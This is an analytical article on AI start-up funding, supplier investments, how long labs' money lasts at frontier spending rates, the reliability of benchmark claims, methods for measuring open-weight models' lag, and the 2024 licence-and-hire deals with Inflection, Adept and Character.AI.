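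Amazon is also Anthropic's main cloud provider, so some of the money it invests will come back as payment for computing. Such arrangements are common. Ineffable Intelligence, the London start-up of the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, counts Nvidia and Google among its investors and will use a large cluster of Nvidia chips on Google's cloud, according to FutureSearch. Nvidia has also made what it calls "a significant investment" in Thinking Machines, another of its customers.

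Nvidia does this on a very large scale. Its quarterly report put its equity investments at $99 billion in late July 2026, though not all of that is in AI labs (NVIDIA, 2026). It had committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, "subject to certain contingencies".

Nvidia had a reason to invest in Safe Superintelligence even if it was unsure about the lab's research, because the deal won it a prominent customer from a competitor. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the lab had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia disclosed no amount when it announced the investment in July 2026, but *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) puts the amount at $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. FutureSearch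 counts about $3 billion more from earlier rounds, so more than 60 per cent of the lab's funding comes from a company that wants to sell it chips.

The deal may also have cost Nvidia less than $5 billion, if the hardware it sells to Safe Superintelligence would otherwise have gone unsold. Nvidia's gross margin is 75 per cent, so hardware it sells for $5 billion costs about $1.25 billion to make. If Safe Superintelligence spent the whole investment on such hardware, Nvidia would have exchanged $1.25 billion worth of production for $5 billion of shares. But Nvidia reports that it can't currently make enough hardware to meet demand. If another customer would have paid the full price, the shares cost Nvidia $5 billion.

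A lab can train on chips no matter who paid for them, so money from suppliers counts in full towards an estimate of the lab's compute. Money from suppliers is weaker evidence that disinterested investors believe in the lab. This distinction would not have helped much in telling Inflection and Anthropic apart in 2023, because both had suppliers among their investors.

Some supplier support does not appear in funding totals. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will rent, in return for a near-exclusive right to fill it with Nvidia hardware. The guarantee can end once OpenAI has a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI received no cash, but without a guarantor the landlord might not have accepted a tenant with OpenAI's finances. A small lab without such backing has to pay from what it has raised or keep its contracts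 short.

### Converting money into time

Chip prices and the size of a competitive training run both change quickly, so a sum of money is easier to interpret as time at a leader's rate of spending:

weeks at the leader's pace = 52 × money available for compute ÷ leader's compute spending per year

A lab can spend on compute only what remains after other costs, which for a start-up with few customers are mostly staff. Safe Superintelligence has around 50 people. If each costs $2 million a year, which is a guess, staff would cost $100 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of $8 billion over two years. Reflection is more typical, with about 230 people. At the same cost per person, it would spend $460 million a year on staff, compared with about $2.1 billion on its two known compute contracts, so compute would take roughly 80 per cent of the combined total.

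OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Ignoring staff costs, Safe Superintelligence's $8 billion would last 8.3 weeks at that rate. It would have lasted about six months at OpenAI's 2025 rate of $16.3 billion a year. But about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went on serving customers, and Safe Superintelligence has none. If the split is the same in 2026, the $8 billion would cover nearly 17 weeks of OpenAI's research compute.

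The table applies the formula to six start-ups, again ignoring staff. The funding figures come from FutureSearch, except for Discovery Loop's. The last column uses Anthropic's compute spending of almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

| Start-up | Raised | Days at OpenAI's 2026 rate | Days at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 58 | 74 |
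| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | 34 | 42 |
| Thinking Machines | at least $2 billion | 15 | 18 |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 9 | 11 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 8 | 10 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 8 | 9 |

Discovery Loop is the newest of these labs. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it with three colleagues in August 2026 to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the lab had closed its first round, led by the venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also taken part.

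The six start-ups have together raised about $18 billion, enough to pay for a little over four months of OpenAI's compute. Anthropic raised nearly three times as much new money in May 2026. The start-ups' total includes money they have already spent.

Inflection broke up even though, by this measure, it was better placed in 2023 than any of these start-ups is now. At $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 would have cost roughly $2.6 billion a year. Inflection's $1.5 billion would have lasted about seven months at OpenAI's pace, more than three times as long as Safe Superintelligence's money would last today.

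### How long the money lasts at a lab's own pace

Start-ups don't have to match OpenAI's spending, and most don't try, so a second calculation divides a lab's money by its own costs to show when it will have to raise more. Reflection's two compute contracts and the staff estimate above come to nearly $2.6 billion a year. If Reflection still had all of its $4.6 billion, the money would last about 21 months.

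Reflection's contracts run longer than that. Its lease with SpaceXAI is for $150 million a month through 2029, according to The Next Web. Counting from July 2026, that is 42 payments, or $6.3 billion. The Nebius contract adds at least $1 billion. Together they come to at least $2.7 billion more than Reflection has ever raised. Reflection isn't bound to pay all of this, because the SpaceXAI lease has a 90-day exit clause. But unless it raises another large round or finds customers, the plan fails and it could lose much of its compute within months.

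The gap is wider for Thinking Machines. By late 2025 OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year on 1.9 gigawatts, or nearly $13 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $2 billion would cover about eight weeks of the gigawatt that Thinking Machines has announced. Newer chips may change the price, and the $2 billion may not include all of Nvidia's investment. Even so, Thinking Machines can't have the money for a full gigawatt yet, so the announcement is better read as an option to expand than as compute the lab has paid for.

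The leading labs have also committed to spend more money than they have. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a lower figure from the same filing. The two figures probably cover different obligations, but both are more than four times the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand.

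Anthropic can sign such contracts because its customers pay most of its bills. It still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and by May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, enough to cover compute spending of almost $10 billion a quarter. A start-up without sales has to buy every new chip with investors' money, so comparing how much labs have raised understates the leaders' advantage. For a challenger, growing revenue may be a better sign than a large round, because it makes a single failed fundraising attempt less likely to end the work.

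### Would a better method need less money?

Investors argue that the new labs may exploit approaches that OpenAI and Anthropic have overlooked, according to Drew (2025) in *Robotics Data Startup Raises $40 Million Led By Bessemer*. A small team with a much better method could then reach the same capability with a fraction of the compute, so supporters don't expect these start-ups to win by spending.

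If Safe Superintelligence spends its $8 billion over two years, or $4 billion a year, its method would need to get 12.5 times as much from each dollar of compute to match OpenAI's 2026 spending. To match only the research half of that spending, it would need to get about six times as much, and AMI Labs, with about $0.5 billion a year, would need nearly 50 times as much. OpenAI's spending will probably keep growing, which would raise all these numbers. A sixfold gain in efficiency is demanding but conceivable, especially if current methods are far from the best possible. The challenger would also have to keep the method to itself, because OpenAI could otherwise apply it with much more compute.

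Safe Superintelligence is the best test of the argument so far, and the result is mixed. It worked for two years with a very small team and no more than about $3 billion, so looking for a new approach may be fairly cheap. But its chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, then sought much more compute, saying in the announcement by NVIDIA (2026) that the lab had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Sutskever has argued that simply scaling up today's language models brings diminishing returns, yet even a lab founded on a different approach seems to need a large computer once it has something that works.

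Dean reports that Discovery Loop's 43 staff are each at least ten times as productive as people the team has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that the announcement doesn't specify. If so, they could do the work of at least 430 people. They would still need chips for their experiments, and faster researchers usually want to run more experiments. Dean gives "the right compute resources" as one reason such a small company can already run experiments on the scale of much larger organisations. The round amounts to about $28 million per employee, far more than the company would need for salaries alone.

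FutureSearch's further objection to Discovery Loop is that Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to automate AI research, with much more compute, so they haven't overlooked the start-up's approach. Discovery Loop could still win by doing the same thing better. But a small lab that uses the leaders' own method has a weaker case for needing less money than AMI Labs does, whose founder expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence.

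### What a valuation measures

A valuation is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares. Only the investors who bought in the round have to accept that price, and others may think it absurd. The investors are also buying a chance at a very large payoff, so they can pay a great deal for a lab they expect to fail.

Safe Superintelligence was reportedly valued at about $32 billion. If success would make it worth $965 billion, as much as Anthropic was in May 2026, an investor who ignores the years of waiting would expect to break even if the lab had just a 3.3 per cent chance of success. The required chance is lower if a failed lab has some value, for instance because a larger company would pay to hire its team, as happened with Inflection. Investors could therefore value the lab at $32 billion while thinking it will almost certainly not reach the frontier.

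Investors can also value a lab highly well before it has strong results. Reflection's March 2026 round valued it at $25 billion, excluding the new money. Seven months later it released Beam 1.0, which scored 24 points below the fifth-placed model on the Artificial Analysis index. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within four months of its founding, and *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that the company has said little about what it will sell. Investors in such rounds mostly judge founders by what they achieved at earlier employers.

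FutureSearch argues from these prices that investors in the new labs must expect today's methods to level off, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would build superintelligence before a start-up could catch up. Some investors may believe this, but they don't need a firm view on it to bet on a 3 per cent chance of a huge payoff. Some may also expect to sell their shares at a higher price long before anyone builds superintelligence.

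Investors occasionally know something that outsiders don't. Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence after getting what it called "rare access" to research that the lab has kept secret from nearly everyone else, so the investment is better evidence than a round based on reputation. But Reuters' sources said the deal came together within weeks, and Nvidia stood to gain a customer whether or not the research worked. The investment should make outsiders think it more likely that the lab has found something worth trying at a larger scale, but it doesn't show whether the larger version will work.

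## Checking benchmark claims and measuring a lab's lag in months

Nvidia saw some of Safe Superintelligence's research before investing, but most outsiders have to judge a lab by its published test scores. For Inflection and Adept, nearly all of those scores came from the companies themselves. In November 2023 Inflection AI announced that its model Inflection-2 was "the second most capable LLM in the world today". Two months later Adept (2024) ranked its own Fuyu-Heavy third among multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Readers can judge such a ranking better if they know who ran the tests, which version of each rival the company chose, what it left out and whether the rivals had already released something better.

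### What Inflection and Adept reported

Inflection AI's technical memo *Inflection-1* (June 2023) called the company's first model the best in its "compute class", meaning models trained with no more compute than Google's PaLM 540B from 2022. Inflection guessed the compute of models whose developers hadn't published it, and on that basis placed GPT-4 outside the class and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 inside it.

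The memo has scores for GPT-3.5 on five tests:

| Test | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 72.7 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.8 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 83.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Inflection-1 beat GPT-3.5 on four of the five tests, by between 0.3 and 5.8 points, and lost the programming test by 12.7. Inflection tested its own model and copied the other scores from OpenAI's report, so nobody tested the models side by side. Some differences in training and testing worked against Inflection. It tested its model before any fine-tuning, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some of GSM8K's practice problems.

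The choice of rival matters more, because GPT-4 had replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's best model three months earlier and was well ahead on most of these tests. Inflection acknowledged this in the memo, placing Inflection-1 behind GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. But the memo included no model from Anthropic, so Inflection-1 ranked third only among the models Inflection had chosen.

Inflection-2 had the same problem, since Inflection AI compared it with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Grok-1 when newer models were already out. According to a model list from Epoch AI, Anthropic had released Claude 2.1 the day before the announcement, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo two weeks before it. The news site The Decoder pointed out that Google would soon replace PaLM 2 with Gemini. Inflection-2 was also a distant second to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, scoring 89.0 against 95.3, although Inflection AI warned that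 OpenAI had used a secret set of questions and that the two results weren't directly comparable.

*Inflection-2.5* (2024), Inflection AI's last big claim before its break-up, reported more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance with only 40 per cent of the training compute. A ratio of scores makes two models look closer than they are. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, and 94 per cent of that is 81.2. A model with that score gets 18.8 per cent of the questions wrong instead of 13.6, which is 38 per cent more mistakes. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would reach 29 per cent of GPT-4's score.

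The ratio also depends heavily on the mix of tests. Inflection AI put Inflection-1 at 72 per cent of GPT-4's level overall. Based on the scores in the table, it reached 84 per cent of GPT-4's score on MMLU and 53 per cent on HumanEval.

The software developer Willison (2024) remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's training compute was public. It wasn't, so Inflection must have based its 40 per cent figure on an estimate. If Inflection-2.5 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, as Inflection-2 did, then Inflection assumed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, roughly a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. An error of that size would hardly change the conclusion that Inflection-2.5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.

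The test conditions are a bigger concern. The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4* reported that Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4 on MMLU with a more complex prompt. Its 85th-percentile score on a physics entrance exam for graduate students came from a majority vote over eight attempts. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Inflection then found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples were faulty, corrected them, and reported a result closer to what it had expected. The correction may well be right, since Inflection published the new version for anyone to check, but a company has more reason to look for mistakes in a test when its model scores lower than expected.

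By then GPT-4 was also an old point of comparison. For one of the programming tests, Inflection used a GPT-4 result from May 2023. Willison counted Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5 in GPT-4's class, where GPT-4 had no rivals a month earlier. Inflection had nearly caught up with the best model of 2023, but several other labs did so at about the same time.

Adept's third place depended on a very small margin. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3, compared with 47.9 for Gemini Pro, Google's mid-sized model, and 59.4 for Gemini Ultra, its largest. If Adept used the test's 900-question validation set, Fuyu-Heavy beat Gemini Pro by about four questions, while the sampling error on each score is around 1.7 points. Fuyu-Heavy also led Gemini Pro by 0.3 points on MMLU but trailed on the three other text tests in the same comparison.

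Adept said that GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra were 10 to 20 times bigger than its model, Fuyu-Heavy, although neither OpenAI nor Google had published a size. Adept called understanding software interfaces the model's "killer feature" but gave no score for it, even though this ability mattered most to the company's plan. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro 22 days after Adept's announcement.

Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. Epoch AI lists Inflection-1 as available on a website but not through an API, which testers need to send a model thousands of questions automatically. The list has no capability score for it.

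### Independent scores on a changing scale

The challengers of 2026 mostly release their models, so others can test them. Thinking Machines also made more modest claims than Inflection had. When it released Inkling in July, it made clear that the model was not the strongest available and marketed it as one that companies could customise, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

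Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and gives every model the same instructions and no worked examples, which removes most of the problems with Inflection's comparisons. One possible bias remains in the office-work part of the index, which carries 15 per cent of the weight. Three language models grade the answers there, so that no model family has too much influence. But the three come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so if models tend to give higher scores to answers like their own, this part of the index could favour those labs over the challengers.

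The larger difficulty is that Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. A score means little without its version:

| | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Inkling | 41 | 25 (version uncertain) | 12 |
| Beam 1.0 | not yet released | 30 | 18 |
| Weight of tests with private questions or answers | 20% | 45% | about 60% |

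Inkling was the best American open-weight model at its release, scoring 41, three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). The same model scores 12 in Artificial Analysis' *Inkling*, which uses version 5 of its index. A third score, 25, appears in an undated Portuguese edition, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, and probably comes from a version in between. FutureSearch reports that Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 in October and 18 a month later, again without any change to the model.

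Beam's 30 and Inkling's 25 therefore can't be compared with the 46 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored on version 5. On version 5, Beam is 28 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling is 34 behind. Thinking Machines' much smaller Inkling 2 Mini scored 20, ahead of both Beam and Inkling.

Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 lost a fifth of its score and Inkling lost about two fifths, if Inkling's score of 25 is from version 4.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) added private tests "to prevent gaming" and made its tests harder at the same time, so Inkling's larger fall may have either of two explanations. A model trained on material resembling the public tests would lose more when private ones replaced them, but harder tests can also lower weaker models' scores more than strong ones', even without gaming.

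The gap between the best open-weight and closed models depends on the version in the same way. It was 6 points in April 2026 and 19 in early December.

### Turning a score into days

A lag in days is easier to interpret than a gap in points, provided that a single index has scored all the models involved:

lag = date considered − date when a leading model first reached the challenger's best score

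For the lag at release, the date considered is the challenger's release date. For the current lag, it is today.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to the best open-weight models, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) dates to 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters 64 days later, on 4 November. Measured to 3 December, the lag was 93 days.

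Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level at its launch, which Artificial Analysis (2026) dates to 9 June. Amazon published Ergo's parameters 175 days later, on 1 December, so by 3 December the lag was 177 days.

A challenger's best score stays the same between releases, so its lag grows by one day every day and then drops when it releases a better model. Suppose a lab releases a model with a lag of 64 days and then nothing for 120 days. Its lag just before the next release is 184 days, and its average over the period is 124. The lag at release is the lowest in the period, so quoting only that figure understates how far behind the lab is on average.

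A new model from a leader widens the gap in points, but its release doesn't change this kind of lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.1 points below the best score at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Kimi K2.6's lag grew by only those three days, because the date when a leading model first reached 151.6 had not changed.

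The choice of release date can change the measured lag by a week or more. Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, 56 days after Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka wanted to know what people could download, so 4 November was the right date for him. The earlier date is better for judging how far behind Moonshot itself was.

The leaders' dates aren't always clear either. The count for Ergo starts on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5, but a week later Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the model wasn't available for use.

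All these figures measure backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leaders were at the challenger's current level. Forward-looking lag is how long the challenger will take to reach the leaders' current level. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to match it. DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Those 130 days were the backward-looking lag in January and, in hindsight, the forward-looking lag in September.

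The forward-looking lag for today's best models is still unknown. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Moonshot would reach that score in about three months if it gains 10 points a month, or about six months if it gains 5. The 93-day figure is a good forecast only if Moonshot improves as fast as the leaders recently did.

Averaging past catch-ups can make the recent lag look too short. Of the scores that leaders reached recently, challengers have matched only those that took them a short time, so the average leaves out the slower cases that they have not yet matched. Researchers can avoid this by recording each gap under the date when the challenger closed it, as in Raschka's release figures.

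### Why different methods disagree

Inflection's history shows how much the measured lag can depend on the rule for catching up. Among the leading labs' models in Inflection's memo, GPT-3.5 scored below Inflection-1 on MMLU, while PaLM 2 and GPT-4 scored above it. Against OpenAI alone, Inflection-1's lag is therefore counted from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and comes to 100 days. Inflection-2.5 was much better but, by the company's own account, still slightly worse than GPT-4, so its lag is counted from the same day and comes to 359 days. The measured lag more than tripled even though Inflection had gone from 72 to 94 per cent of GPT-4's performance.

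This happens because the leading score rises in jumps, and a challenger that falls just short of it gets no credit for being close. A more lenient rule would count Inflection-2.5 as level with GPT-4 if the difference was within the margin of error, and would measure the lag from the day a clearly better model overtook GPT-4. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year, so in March 2024 that lag would have been close to zero. Both rules are defensible, but for this model their results differ by almost a year.

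Epoch AI uses a lenient rule to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It randomly resampled its test scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central score would raise the average to six months. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

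Kimi K2.6 illustrates where the extra two months come from. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score by 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind at release. But Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central scores of several later leaders.

Another approach measures the lag on individual tests instead of a composite index. It sets a threshold at every 5 per cent on a test's scale, finds the first closed and the first open-weight model to cross each one, and records the time between them. Across 17 benchmarks with about 110 usable crossings, open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones in spring 2026. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both kinds of test.

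| Method | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| One index, at release (Raschka) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| The same index, a month later (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Daily average, lenient rule (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Daily average, strict rule (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| Thresholds on nine public tests | spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Thresholds on eight private tests | spring 2026 | 8–10 months |

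These results conflict less than they seem to. Raschka's 64-day figure is for one strong model on the day its parameters came out, while Epoch AI's average includes the long waits between releases. Open-weight models may also have narrowed the gap between May and November. Raschka found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous big release, was 95 days behind when it came out.

The threshold method tends to give longer lags because a strong new model crosses several thresholds at once, including some that leaders crossed long before. One of these crossings gave Kimi K2.5 a gap of ten months, although the model as a whole was not that far behind the frontier. The method measures how long a gap lasted before a new model closed it, which isn't quite the same as how far behind that model is. Luck also biases the results, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers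 usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck.

None of this explains why the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests. The method was the same for both groups.

### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train more directly towards public tests. This can happen without cheating, since questions and answers from a public test spread across the internet and end up in training data unless the developer filters them out. A developer can also adjust a model repeatedly to raise its score on a known test, or generate practice tasks that resemble the test. In each case, the score rises by more than the model's ability on other work. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

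If that is right, the private figure is closer to the truth, and the gap on real work could be even larger. Most private tests consist of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, and all developers practise on tasks like these. The leading labs also have many business customers whose problems never appear in any test, and they can use that experience in training.

But some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. Owners of secret questions don't want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, where the developer could keep them, so they usually use another company that runs a downloaded copy of the model and promises not to store the questions. These copies sometimes score slightly lower than the model does on its developer's servers, because of software faults or shortcuts in the setup. This makes open-weight models look further behind, mostly on private tests.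 Running a public test on both the developer's servers and the outside host would reveal the problem, though a small loss is hard to detect.

Some labs have also had more access to "private" tests than others. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed labs' servers each time someone tested their models. If either helped the leaders, they crossed thresholds too early, which lengthened the measured lag. An estimate of 8 to 10 months is therefore probably too high for the private tests themselves, even if it is a fair guess for real work.

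Scores from different testers shouldn't go on the same timeline. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own version of ARC-AGI-2 and got 46 per cent, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5. The official scores for the last two are about 69 and 85, so CAISI's setup evidently produced scores about six points lower. Placing DeepSeek's 46 among official results would therefore make the model look older than it is. Within CAISI's own results, DeepSeek was still clearly well behind both other models.

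Unreleased models push the other way. Every method here starts counting when a leader releases a model, but the leader may have had it for months. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician appears in Epoch AI's data as unreleased and has no score on the index. Epoch AI notes that leading labs hold back some of their best models for reasons of safety, business or competition, and Raschka adds that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Challengers also finish their models before they publish them, so only the difference counts:

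true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the challenger held its own back

If Anthropic had held Claude Fable 5.1 back for four months and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for one, the 64-day lag would become roughly 155 days. These holding times are invented, since neither company publishes them. Correcting for real holding times would probably lengthen the measured lag in most cases, because a leader can use an unreleased model in its own research, while an open-weight challenger gains little from keeping a finished model to itself.

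### How far behind are Thinking Machines, Reflection and Meta?

No one has published a lag for Inkling or Beam, but we can make a rough estimate from other models. In April 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 26 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' index. If Inkling's 25 is from the same version, Inkling was about as capable as those two models. Leading labs had passed that level by 18 November 2025, judging from Kimi K2.6's score on Epoch AI's index. Inkling came out on 15 July 2026, so Thinking Machines was about eight months behind.

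Reflection's Beam scored 30 on a slightly later revision of version 4.3, somewhat better than MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 26. FutureSearch dates Beam's release to 16 October, 332 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so Reflection was probably a little less than eleven months behind. Both labs' estimates rely on two indexes with different tests, and either could easily be wrong by two or three months. Even with that much error, both labs were clearly further behind than Moonshot.

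Meta's lag can be calculated directly because Epoch AI scored its Muse Spark model. Muse Spark got 155.1 points on 8 April 2026, about 62 days after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on 5 February. The actual lag could be much longer or shorter, since the interval for Muse Spark's score runs from 151.5 to 163.7. Meta's lag in April was about the same as Moonshot's 64 days in November, which was measured on a different index, although Meta had far more chips.

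## What became of earlier well-funded challengers

A lab that is eight or eleven months behind may still catch up. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 and now leads it. The start-ups that had raised large sums by 2023 are the best guide to how often this happens, because most of them have since advanced, stalled or lost the people who made them promising.

Three earlier challengers lost their founders in 2024 through licence-and-hire deals. In such a deal, a large company hires a start-up's founders and other staff and pays for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but doesn't buy the company.

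### The three deals of 2024

Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's three founders. Most of the company's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The $650 million works out to at least $9 million for each person Microsoft hired. The Decoder reported that $620 million was for the licence and $30 million was for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring.

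Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors would get back 1.5 times what they had invested. But $650 million would cover that return on only $433 million of investment, and Inflection had raised $1.5 billion. Some of that had come as cloud credit, and other investors may have accepted worse terms.

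Inflection kept its models and its chatbot, Pi, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated its deal with Microsoft. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports that Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and promised it temporary engineering support. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, though the CMA redacted the details. By August Inflection was limiting how many messages free users could send to Pi, to ease the strain on its chips.

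Adept's deal with Amazon followed in June. Its chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders joined Amazon's AGI group, and Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Two more co-founders had left to start their own company well before Amazon's offer. Amazon said that around 20 of Adept's roughly 100 employees would stay at Adept.

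*Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) put the remaining share at about a third and reported that Adept would receive around $25 million, while investors who had put in $414 million would get roughly that amount back from Amazon's money. The founders arranged this because they didn't want their backers to lose out. Albergotti suggests they had a practical motive, since people who may want to start another company can't leave investors with nothing.

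Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 cost the most, though Google took a smaller part of the company. The chatbot company's founders, the engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of their researchers. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported that most of the staff stayed to work on the product. The deal was worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that investors would get $88 a share, about 2.5 times the price in the previous funding round. That was about half of what Character.AI had been aiming for, as it had reportedly hoped to raise money at more than five times its previous valuation.

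### What the absorbed teams built

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft took more than two years to produce a large reasoning model that it compared with the leaders' models. In June 2026 it reported that people preferred its MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 four months earlier.

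The next model, MAI-Base-2, seems to be closer to the frontier. In October Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the pre-trained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). His public claim a month later was weaker. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test of prediction error, where lower is better, and that Suleyman called this "in the same ballpark" as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on the same test and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, so Microsoft has gone well past GPT-4 but still trails OpenAI's latest work.

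It isn't clear how much of this Microsoft owes to Inflection. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), the leader of the Superintelligence team that builds Microsoft's frontier models is Ali Farhadi, who was not part of Inflection. Microsoft also has far more money than Inflection ever had, and Suleyman's comparisons drew on confidential technical information about OpenAI's models. The same people might have achieved much less as an independent company.

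Amazon got less from Adept. Luan's group became the core of a San Francisco lab, which in March 2025 released Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building agents that perform tasks in a web browser. Luan left in February 2026. GeekWire found from LinkedIn profiles that four of the five co-founders had gone by then, two of them to Meta. Amazon closed the San Francisco site in July. GeekWire reported that Nova Act remained on sale and that Amazon's frontier research would continue under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined through a similar deal with the robotics start-up Covariant.

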